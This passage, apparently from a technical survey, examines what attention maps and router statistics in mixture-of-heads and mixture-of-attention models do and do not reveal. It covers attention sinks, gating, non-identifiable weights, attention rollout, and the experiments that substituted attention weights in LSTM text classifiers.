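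More routing does not always help either. The error rose to 3.400 when all eight heads in all 12 layers used routing with the same limit of 512 positions. Learned routing worked well only when the model also had enough local heads.

### Similarity between heads in MoH

MoH, which keeps some heads always active and routes among the rest, offers a comparison with a more suitable baseline. Jin and colleagues compared the heads' attention weights in MoH models with those in standard models. For two heads with weights $A$ and $A'$, their measure is

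$$1-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_s|A_s-A'_s|\Bigr],$$

which is the average share of attention that the two heads place on the same tokens. They also compared the vectors the heads produce, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Similarity of attention weights | Similarity of head outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, standard | 0.516 | 0.041 |
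| Image classifier, MoH | 0.398 | 0.017 |
| Language model, standard | 0.480 | 0.255 |
| Language model, MoH | 0.433 | 0.204 |

Jin and colleagues interpret the lower values as less redundancy and more differentiation among MoH's heads. They argue that routing should have this effect because a routed head learns only from the tokens routed to it, with the gate scaling how much it learns from each, while every head in a standard model learns from every token. The routed heads in effect train on different data and become less alike. The drop is clear in the image classifier but small in the language model.

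The output column is also relevant to the SwitchHead paper's claim about redundancy. In the standard image classifier, two heads place about half their attention on the same tokens, but their outputs are almost unrelated.

### Which tokens select which expert in MoA

The remaining statistics count the router's selections and don't use the attention weights. MoA sends each token to a few attention experts from a pool. Zhang and colleagues first plotted each expert's load, meaning how often the router uses it, for the fourth encoder layer of their larger translation model on the development set of an English-German task. The busiest expert has a load of 5 per cent, the least busy has 1 per cent, and most have between 2 and 4 per cent.

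The paper describes these figures as the percentage of tokens that select an expert, but that can't be right, because every token selects 16 of the 32 experts and so experts must receive half of all tokens on average. The percentages make sense as shares of all selections, where an equal share would be 3.1 per cent. On that reading, about 80 per cent of tokens select the busiest expert and about 16 per cent select the least busy.

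The balanced loads alone can't support Zhang and colleagues' inference that the experts have different roles with substantially different groups of tokens. A router that picked 16 experts at random for every token would produce even flatter loads, and its experts would have no distinct roles.

Their other analysis is more informative. For each expert, they looked for the words most strongly associated with it, using the score

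$$\frac{p(\text{token},\text{expert})}{p(\text{token})\,p(\text{expert})} .$$

This is pointwise mutual information without the usual logarithm, and leaving out the logarithm doesn't change the ranking. A score of 1 means the word is routed to the expert as often as words are in general. In the first encoder layer, the top words for one expert were Costasur, Kaliningrad, Freiburg, Brava and Jesolo, and for another Marx, Jarzembowski, Reding, Donald and Socrates. The top words for other experts were technical terms such as JPEG and DSLR, computer words such as Outlook and Excel, or adverbs.

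The highest possible score here is low. If half of all tokens select an expert, a word that selects it every time scores only 2. A word that occurs once and happens to select the expert also scores 2, so the top of each list favours rare words. Place names may therefore be a small part of the expert's load, even with five of them at the top of its list. Still, a router whose choices did not depend on the meaning or use of words would be unlikely to produce such tidy lists for several experts.

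The router in the first layer can only sort words by their own vectors and positions, because no attention has yet brought in information from the rest of the sentence. Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to see clear patterns in the other encoder layers. The experts there may not specialise, or they may respond to something a list of words would not show, such as a word's role in its sentence.

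These lists also describe only the receiving token. They show that "Freiburg" tends to select a certain expert, but not which source tokens "Freiburg" then attends to. Finding that out would require averaging the expert's attention weights over many rows for place names and comparing them with the weights other experts give in the same sentences.

An earlier design suggests that unreadable lists don't rule out useful specialisation. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues built a translation model in *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (2020) in which each attention layer has eight experts, each made up of seven of the layer's eight heads. The gates depend on the average vector of the whole sentence, and the model normally combines all eight experts instead of selecting a few.

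The team assigned each sentence to the expert with the largest gate. In the first encoder layer, each expert received between 9 and 16 per cent of the sentences. The team also measured how evenly the gates spread over the experts, using the entropy $-\sum_i g_i\ln g_i$. It averaged 1.91, compared with 2.08 for eight equal gates. This is equivalent to an even spread over about 6.8 experts, so the gates favoured some experts only mildly. The team also looked for words associated with each expert. One expert's list included "computing" and "decentralized", but most lists had no clear pattern.

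Peng and colleagues then kept only the expert with the largest gate in each layer. The model lost 0.3 points of BLEU, a score that compares translations with human reference versions. A similar model without learned gates lost 0.8 points when they kept a random expert in each layer. So the learned gates seem to carry useful information about which expert suits a sentence, even though nobody could identify a topic from the word lists. Keeping a random expert in the model with learned gates would have been a closer control, because the two models also differed in training.

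### Head loads by category and task

Jin and colleagues measured the load on each head in the final MoH layer, meaning the number of times it was active divided by the number of tokens, and compared these loads across kinds of input. For an image classifier and an image generator, they used the categories desk, goldfish and ice cream. For a language model, they used three sets of questions: LogiQA, which tests logical deduction; PIQA, which tests knowledge of the physical world; and WinoGrande, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. The loads varied considerably between categories and between tasks. They conclude that the model adapts to different tasks by assigning heads differently.

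This comparison is more useful than a single overall load because it can show that routing depends on content, but it lacks a measure of ordinary variation. If the loads for two random halves of the goldfish images differ almost as much as the loads for goldfish and desks, the categories explain little. The three sets of questions also differ in format, length and vocabulary, and a router could respond to any of these without distinguishing logical from physical reasoning.

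A load plot also may not show a change in how much a head contributes. The always-active heads have a load of 100 per cent for every category, but Jin and colleagues found that their gates varied more between categories than the routed heads' gates did. They suggest that routed heads adapt by switching on and off, while always-active heads can adapt only through their gates.

The plots for the converted LLaMA3-8B model need a different interpretation because its router has no learned parameters. It always uses the first 16 heads of each layer and ranks the others by the length of their query vectors. The load plot therefore shows which heads tend to produce long queries on a given task. A longer query scales up all of a head's attention scores, which concentrates its attention weights, but it remains unknown which tokens receive that attention.

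### How training shapes the loads

Left to themselves, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others then receive too little training. MoA and MoH both counter this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective. In its standard form, as *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets it out, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{LB}=\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i ,$$

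where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ the average probability the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. With two experts and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both $f$ and $P$, the expression after $\alpha$ is 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64. With equal shares it falls to 1, its minimum. Both teams set the strength to 0.01. The balanced loads in MoA are therefore what its designers trained it to have, and they reveal little about how the experts would otherwise divide the work.

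Experts can still specialise when their loads are balanced. If half the text is law and half is medicine, one expert can process all the law and another all the medicine, and each will have half the load. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports a less extreme case in a mixture-of-experts language model, where routing differed by subject area, and differed more in deeper layers, even where overall loads were balanced. The paper measures this using the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the router's choices in different areas, and the mutual information between area and expert. The same figures could be computed for MoA's attention experts.

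This study and the other recent ones on balancing cover mixture-of-experts models in general. The experts in these models are usually feed-forward networks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The studies show how routing statistics behave under a given kind of training, but contain no evidence about attention weights.

The method of computing the penalty also affects what kinds of specialisation can develop. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) points out that many implementations compute it separately on small batches of text, so the router has to spread tokens evenly within every batch. This discourages it from sending a whole subject area to particular experts and, according to the paper, partly explains why most such models show routing patterns only at the level of individual tokens. The MoA paper defines its penalty over a single sequence, which may help explain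 why its experts' clearest specialisations are in words rather than sentence topics.

In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), the clarity of a routing plot depended on the training objective. With ordinary training, or with a balancing loss added, the plots were diffuse and no task matched a particular expert. A loss that rewarded routing by task produced plots in which most of each task went to one expert. A clear plot may therefore reflect the loss chosen by the designers. The three versions reached comparable accuracy, so a diffuse plot does not mean that the model performs worse.

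Balancing also gives the router no direct information about whether it chose well. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that the common balancing losses depend on the router's scores and overall counts, but not on the experts' outputs or on how another choice would have changed the prediction. A high load therefore doesn't show that an expert was the best choice for the tokens it received.

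Researchers disagree about how much experts specialise. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found a small group of experts that took most of the routing weight in every subject area, even in models that already had always-active experts. Experts outside this group handled more specialised knowledge. This could be compatible with the differences between subject areas in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, if those differences come from the experts outside the group.

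*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) is harder to reconcile with it. That paper found that deeper layers used nearly identical experts for unrelated inputs, especially in reasoning models, whereas *Let's Scale Step by Step* found the most specialisation in deeper layers. The two papers studied different models and used different measures, so neither result settles what MoA or MoH would show. The explanation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* does apply to MoA, because MoA's router is also a single matrix applied to the token's representation. Such a router gives similar scores to tokens with similar representations. On this account, MoA's first layer has a place-name expert because place names already had similar vectors when they reached the router.

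## What the mathematics says an attention weight leaves out

A layer's equations show how much each source token changes the layer's output, because the output is a sum with a separate term for each source token. The attention weight is only one factor in that term. Averages of attention weights and counts of a router's selections don't measure how much a token changes the output.

### One token's contribution in a SwitchHead layer

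SwitchHead routes value projections by source token and output projections by receiving token. Substituting the formula for the value vectors into the formula for the output gives the contribution of source token $s$ to receiving token $t$, through value projection $e$ and output projection $e'$ of one head:

$$c_{t,s}=a_{t,s}\cdot g^{\text{src}}_{s,e}\cdot x_sW_V^{e}\cdot g^{\text{out}}_{t,e'}\cdot W_O^{e'} .$$

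The factors are, in order, the attention weight, the source gate, the projected value, the output gate and the output projection. An attention map plots only the attention weight. Csordás and colleagues usually start with two selected value projections and two selected output projections, so each cell of a head's map represents four products of these five factors.

Suppose a head gives "Paris" an attention weight of 0.7 and "hotel" a weight of 0.3. The router selects one value projection for each token, with a gate of 0.2 for "Paris" and 0.9 for "hotel". Each projected value is multiplied by the token's weight and gate, which gives a factor of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "Paris" and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "hotel". If the projected values are equally long, "hotel" contributes almost twice as much as "Paris", although its weight on the map is less than half as large.

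With one projection selected on each side, a source gate scales a whole column of the map and an output gate scales a whole row. The output gate therefore can't change how the tokens in a row rank. A dark vertical stripe in the maps of SwitchHead's language models contributes almost nothing to the output if the source gate of its token is close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that the gates have a large effect on performance. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced SwitchHead's design to a single expert, so the gate had nothing to select and only scaled the value vector. The design still produced substantial performance gains.

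### The length of the projected vectors

The example assumed equally long vectors, but in trained models the lengths vary. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each token's whole contribution instead of its weight alone. For an unrouted head this is

$$\lVert a_{t,s}\,f(x_s)\rVert=a_{t,s}\,\lVert f(x_s)\rVert,\qquad f(x_s)=v_sW_O .$$

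They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, using the same 992 Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. Within a head, the standard deviation of $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ was on average 22 per cent of its mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two tokens with equal weights could differ thirteenfold in length.

Accounting for vector length changed the interpretation of attention weights most for the markers that separate sentences. Clark and colleagues had found very large weights on these markers and suspected that heads attend to them when there is nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the markers contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06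 for ordinary tokens. For ordinary tokens, then, differences in length make the weight a less precise measure of contribution but don't systematically offset it.

BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which attention maps don't show. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was just 0.06. In a German-English translation model, the lengths of the contributions gave more accurate word alignments than earlier work had obtained from weights.

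For routed models, the method needs a small change so that it uses the projections and gates that were active for each cell. In BERT, each head has one value of $\lVert f(x_s)\rVert$ per source token. In SwitchHead, the value also depends on the output projections that the receiving token selects, so it can differ from row to row within one head. In MoA, each expert has its own output projection, so the same source token can have a long vector in one expert and a short one in another.

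The length of a token's contribution still leaves out its direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The norm-based analysis ranks the third token last, but the other two cancel, so the output, (0, 1), comes entirely from the third. Even a contribution that isn't canceled may not affect the model's answer, since later layers may not use it.

### Why heads attend to uninformative tokens

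BERT's separators are an example of attention sinks. In language models with a causal mask, the sink is usually the first token of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the example of a 160-token text, in which a first token that receives half of the attention has about eighty times its even share.

The usual explanation, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also gives, starts from the softmax function, whose weights must add up to 1 even when no source token is relevant. A head can still contribute almost nothing by giving most of its weight to a token with a value vector close to zero. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured such near-zero vectors for the first token in several models with standard attention. When they set these vectors to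 exactly zero, performance barely dropped.

If the sink contributes nothing, the head's output can be rewritten as

$$o_t=(1-a_{t,\text{sink}})\sum_{s\ne\text{sink}}\tilde a_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad \tilde a_{t,s}=\frac{a_{t,s}}{1-a_{t,\text{sink}}} .$$

The new weights $\tilde a$ add up to 1 over the remaining tokens, and the factor in front works like a gate. With 0.95 on the sink and 0.04 on "hotel", the head gives "hotel" 80 per cent of its remaining attention but scales the result by 0.05. Fu and colleagues conclude that standard attention already contains a form of expert routing, with heads as the experts. Every head still runs, so this routing saves no computation, but it means the first column of an ordinary attention map shows how active the head is.

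Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention needs an attention sink for some tasks. In the task used for the proof, each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens up to and including it, excluding a fixed starting token. At every other position, it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model whose worst-case error is close enough to zero must, with high probability, give almost all its attention weight to the starting token at every non-trigger position.

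In outline, the value projection has to preserve the tokens' content because the model needs it at the trigger. At other positions, where the output should be zero, any appreciable weight on an ordinary token would write some of that content into the output. Only the starting token, which has no variable content, can take the weight without doing this. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task with no sink by replacing softmax with ReLU scores, which can all be zero at once.

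The task is artificial, but it resembles what some heads in real models do. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the starting token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code and idle on Wikipedia text.

Softmax alone doesn't explain why the first token becomes the sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the causal mask, which makes the first token visible from every position and keeps attention from updating it with information from other tokens. The paper also suggests that sinks may be useful because they could make the tokens' representations grow alike more slowly from layer to layer.

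### What happens when a gate follows attention

If sinks arise because a head has no other way to switch off, a gate that can switch it off should remove them. Qiu and colleagues tested this while comparing more than 30 variants of gated attention, and their results show what a gate needs to remove sinks. All the models below have 15 billion parameters.

| Gate | Share of attention on first token | Perplexity |
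|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| After attention, separate gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| After attention, one gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| After attention, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| After attention, identical for all inputs | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| After attention, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can close a particular head for a particular receiving token. A gate on the value vectors depends on the source token, so it can't do this, and neither can a gate that never falls below 0.5. Qiu and colleagues write that gating the values does not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show that it falls by 17 percentage points. This gate seems to weaken the sink but leave much of it in place.

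SwitchHead's output gates depend on both the head and the receiving token, and because they use a sigmoid, they can all approach zero together. These results therefore suggest that SwitchHead would have weak sinks. The vertical stripes in its attention maps could be sinks that survive anyway, or tokens that carry useful information. Measuring the first token's share of attention and the length of its gated value vector would help distinguish these explanations.

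MoA is different because the gates of the selected experts must add up to 1. It can lower one expert's gate only by raising another's, so a layer with nothing useful to collect would still need attention sinks. Among the designs that select source tokens, Native Sparse Attention always includes the first block, so every query has a possible sink.

Removing the sink makes maps look more informative, but it can make them easier to misread. An idle head in a standard model has a dark first column. With gating, the head may instead show sharp attention to a meaningful word while its gate is almost zero, so the map no longer shows that the head was inactive.

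### When different weights give the same output

The formulas so far calculate the output from the weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long texts, the output does not determine the weights.

For example, suppose three tokens have the one-number value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Adding $\lambda$ to each outer weight and subtracting $2\lambda$ from the middle one changes neither the total weight nor the output. The weights can therefore range from (0, 1, 0), where the middle token receives all the attention, to (0.5, 0, 0.5), where it receives none, and the output remains 2.

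In general, let $n$ be the number of tokens a head attends to, $d_v$ the length of its value vectors, and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the projected value vectors. For one receiving position with weights $a$, the head's contribution is $aT$. A change $\delta$ in the weights has no effect on it if

$$\delta T=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_s\delta_s=0 .$$

The output projection can't add dimensions that the value vectors lack, so the condition on $T$ amounts to at most $d_v$ independent equations. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 adds one more. With $n$ weights, this leaves at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. A head with 256 source tokens and value vectors of length 64 has at least 256 − 64 − 1 = 191 such directions.

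The output can still leave the attention weights undetermined even though they must be non-negative and sum to one. The count above already includes the sum, and softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps them all positive. The non-negativity requirement does limit how far the weights can move. In the three-token case, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) can only range between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). A sharp map may therefore be almost fixed by the output even when it is not unique.

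*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds a stricter requirement, counting alternative weights only if the head could have produced them through its own computation of scores. This requirement is more relevant to an explanation because the model's queries and keys determine its actual weights exactly. Brunner's proof rules out the inference that the output required this particular map. Experiments that substitute other weights in trained models test the same inference directly.

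Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no influence on the output and plotting the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT, whose value vectors have length 64, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and become less similar as texts grow longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on separators that ordinary attention has in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based analysis.

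Effective attention is also hard to interpret, because its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In the three-token case, it turns (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) into about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The last token now ranks highest only because its value is largest. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that makes the weights unique and keeps them a probability distribution.

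Routing to source tokens can remove the objection, because it reduces $n$. If the router admits 32 tokens and the value vectors have length 64, there are no free directions unless the 32 projected vectors happen to be linearly dependent. If they are independent, the output determines the weights, given the selected tokens and their values.

Large systems usually admit many more tokens than that. Native Sparse Attention selects 16 blocks of 64 tokens, or 1,024 tokens. With value vectors of length 128, as in Qiu's models, this would leave at least 895 free directions. SwitchHead doesn't restrict source tokens. The value vectors in its 47-million-parameter model have length 76, so every row with 78 or more tokens has at least one free direction.

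### Mixing across layers

In the first layer, the column for "hotel" stands for the word itself, but in later layers it stands for the representation at that position, which also contains information from other words. A dark cell in a later layer may therefore mean that the head is collecting information that came from those other words.

Brunner and colleagues estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT by measuring how strongly the representation at each position responds to small changes in each input token. They expressed each response as a share of the position's total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30 per cent of positions responded most strongly to a token other than their own.

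The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an even share would be under 2 per cent, and a position's own token still contributes clearly more than that. The researchers also trained a linear map to recover the original tokens from the last layer's representations, and it recovered 93 per cent of them. Column labels in deep layers therefore correctly name the position, and usually the token that contributes most to it, but most of the content comes from other tokens.

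Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace attention back to the input words. For each layer $l$, it averages the attention matrices of all heads into $A_l$, mixes the result with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the information a position keeps, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1,\qquad \tilde A_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I).$$

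Suppose that in the second of two layers, "it" gives 0.8 of its attention to "hotel" and 0.2 to itself. In the first layer, "hotel" gives 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to itself, while "it" attends only to itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, so the second layer takes 0.4 from "hotel" and 0.6 from "it". After the first layer, "hotel" is 0.45 "Paris" and 0.55 "hotel". Rollout therefore attributes 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the final representation of "it" to "Paris", 0.22 to "hotel" and 0.6 to "it". The second layer's map alone would not show "Paris".

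This calculation treats each attention weight as the share of information that moves, so it ignores the lengths and directions of the value vectors. It also assumes that attention and the existing representation count equally, that all heads matter equally, that contributions never cancel each other, and that the feed-forward networks between the attention layers don't change the shares.

These assumptions can matter a lot when a model has an attention sink. In Qiu's ungated model, the first token receives 47 per cent of attention on average. If every position gave it that share in every layer, each layer of rollout would move to the first token about 23 per cent of the share still attributed to other tokens. After 12 layers, rollout would attribute 96 per cent of the result to the first token, whose value vector may be close to zero.

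In a routed model, averaging the heads equally is also wrong, because the router has already weighted them. For MoA, a natural correction is to weight each selected expert by its gate. These gates add up to 1, so each row of the averaged attention map does too. SwitchHead's gates don't add up to 1, so its rows would need rescaling, which would erase the difference between a layer whose gates are nearly closed and one whose gates are open. Where the router selects source tokens, rollout can follow information that reaches an excluded token's position by another route, but it doesn't include that token's influence on the selection itself.

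### Different attention in models that solve the same task

The identifiability result holds the value vectors fixed and changes the attention weights. If the whole model can change, many more attention maps are possible. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for bracket languages, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right order, so "{()}" is valid but "{(})" is not.

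A program that predicts which closing bracket may come next would normally keep a stack of the open brackets and look at the last one. An attention map could show the same method as a dark cell at the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers found such maps and showed mathematically that attending this way can work.

Wen and colleagues looked for the condition that every perfect model must satisfy. Let $z(q,b)$ be the score of source bracket $b$ when closing bracket $q$ is the receiving token. For every matching pair, with opening bracket $o$ and closing bracket $c$, and any two receiving brackets $q_1$ and $q_2$, the condition is

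$$z(q_1,o)-z(q_1,c)=z(q_2,o)-z(q_2,c).$$

A fixed difference in scores means a fixed ratio of attention weights. The model can then give the two brackets value vectors that point in opposite directions, with lengths that make their weighted contributions cancel in every row. This condition, called balance, does not constrain where the darkest cells appear.

The proof works by inserting more and more copies of a matching pair of brackets into a text. Completed pairs should not affect what comes next. If their contributions don't cancel, they add up until they outweigh everything else, and after the layer rescales its output to a fixed length, the type of the last unmatched bracket is lost. The model then can't predict correctly, so the contributions must cancel.

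Uniform attention satisfies the condition. In "{()", if a head gives all brackets the same weight and the value vectors of "(" and ")" are opposite, those two cancel and only the contribution of "{" remains. Wen and colleagues show that a two-layer model with uniform attention, a causal mask and a starting token can generate brackets of any length. The models they trained with uniform attention reached over 99 per cent accuracy. The attention map of such a model contains no information about the brackets.

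The theorem has several conditions:

- The model has two layers, and the output of the first depends only on each bracket's type and nesting depth.
- Its squared error is as low as possible for texts of every length.
- The layer's rescaling has no lower limit on the length of the vectors it rescales.
- For balance to be necessary, every opening bracket must make a non-zero contribution after the layer subtracts the mean.
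- For balance to be sufficient, the representations of the different brackets must be linearly independent at each depth, and a sufficiently large feed-forward network must follow the attention.

A further theorem covers nearly perfect models, but only if their error on texts of length $N$ is below a small constant times $(q(1-q)/k^2)^N$, where $k$ is the number of bracket types and $q$ is the probability of opening a new bracket. For two types and $q=0.5$, this factor is $(1/16)^N$, or about $10^{-40}$ at 33 tokens. No ordinary training run will reach an error that small, so the evidence for models trained in practice comes from the experiments.

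Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, and all reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. They compared the attention maps of 40 models trained from different starting values by summing the squared differences between cells. On a test sequence, the average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, against 2.85 for random maps. Most of the maps did not resemble a stack.

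When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer in the form the theorem assumes, the average difference fell to 0.24. Training may therefore favour similar maps even where many different ones are mathematically possible, at least with that first layer. Maps still varied considerably when the researchers changed the learning rate or the way the first layer represented the brackets.

The models were highly accurate on short sequences but far from perfect on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned the full rule. Adding a training penalty that encouraged balance improved their accuracy on the longer sequences. Balance, which depends on the scores and value vectors together, was therefore a better guide to generalisation than whether the attention map looked like a stack.

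These models had no router, and the theorem doesn't cover gates or selected tokens. Selecting tokens would rule out some solutions, such as uniform attention over the whole text, while gates add others. In the SwitchHead example, "Paris" and "hotel" had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gates of 0.2 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.14 and 0.27. A head with weights of about 0.34 and 0.66 and a gate of 0.41 for both tokens would give the same products. If the projected values are also the same, the two heads produce the same output for this row, although the first map is darker at "Paris" and the second at "hotel".

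## Experiments that replace or remove attention weights in text classifiers

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested how trained models react when their attention weights are changed. This can't be inferred from a proof that other weights could have produced the same output. The researchers disagreed sharply about the results, and most of them used classifiers much simpler than today's language models.

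In a typical text classifier, a recurrent network (an LSTM) reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each position. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one row of attention weights, with no router or later attention layers to complicate the analysis. But each word's hidden state already contains information from the words around it.

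### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on ten English datasets, including film reviews, news, hospital discharge summaries and question answering.

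"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is deleted. The paper compares each measure with attention using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs.

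| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

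Where there are two numbers, they are the averages for the two classes. The simple encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so its vectors contain nothing from neighbouring words. Attention agrees with the gradient much better for this encoder, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the LSTM mixing words before attention is applied.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradient nor leave-one-out importance is a ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a text could add noise that lowers τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between those two measures, and on nearly every dataset they agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

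To test the second expectation, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste" and the model gave a score of 0.01, close to the negative end. Shuffling changed that score by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the class probabilities by no more than 0.01. For this review, the search put the weight on "was" without changing the prediction. In many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and adversarial weights was close to its maximum of 0.69.

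The Diabetes data were an exception. When a summary mentioned the disease, moving the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because the prediction depends on a few words. Jain and Wallace concluded that in most other cases it is misleading to highlight the heavily weighted words as the reason for a prediction.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the conclusions drawn from the substituted weights. They argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and that finding another doesn't make the first one false.

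They also thought that alternative weights had to exist. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to a single number. By the same count as for attention heads, this leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change.

If a review calls a film "dull" and "pointless", and the hidden state of either word is enough for a negative prediction, moving the attention weight from one word to the other doesn't change the prediction. Each attention map still highlights a good reason for it. Jain and Wallace allow for this possibility, though they would want the model to highlight both words.

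The shift of attention from "waste" to "was" is harder to defend in this way, because few people would accept "was" as a reason for a negative review. The hidden state at "was" may have absorbed the negative tone of the words around it. If so, the model can still use that position, and the mistake is to label it with the word "was". The original map has the same problem, because the hidden state at "waste" also contains information from other words.

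The two sides partly disagree about what a map is supposed to establish. The model gave "waste" a large weight, and this remains true whatever alternative maps exist. The experiment contradicts a different claim about this review, that the model would have predicted something else if it had put its weight elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it is reasonable to demand a unique map if someone wants to know how inputs lead to predictions in this stricter sense.

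Theory has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* rejects the formal arguments against attention as an explanation and claims that its corrected weights give minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the output in tasks that depend on context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

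### Tests that retrain the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention weights can't be replaced independently of the rest of the model, because the LSTM, the attention layer and the classifier learn together and adapt to one another. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, so there was no guarantee that a single model would produce all of them.

The reply therefore included four tests of its own, all on LSTM classifiers with two classes. The first trained a model with equal attention weights on all words. On AG News, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. On 20 Newsgroups, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because little can be learned about whether attention explains a model's predictions if the model doesn't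 need attention. The model's not needing attention may also be why the correlations for 20 Newsgroups were so low.

Next they trained eight models from different starting values to see how much this alone changes the attention weights. The weights were quite stable on SST. On Diabetes, they varied widely for summaries of patients without the disease, which makes the adversarial weights for those summaries less remarkable.

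The third test asked whether attention weights are useful to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, and made it average the words using weights from elsewhere. The F1 scores on the four remaining datasets were:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
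| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

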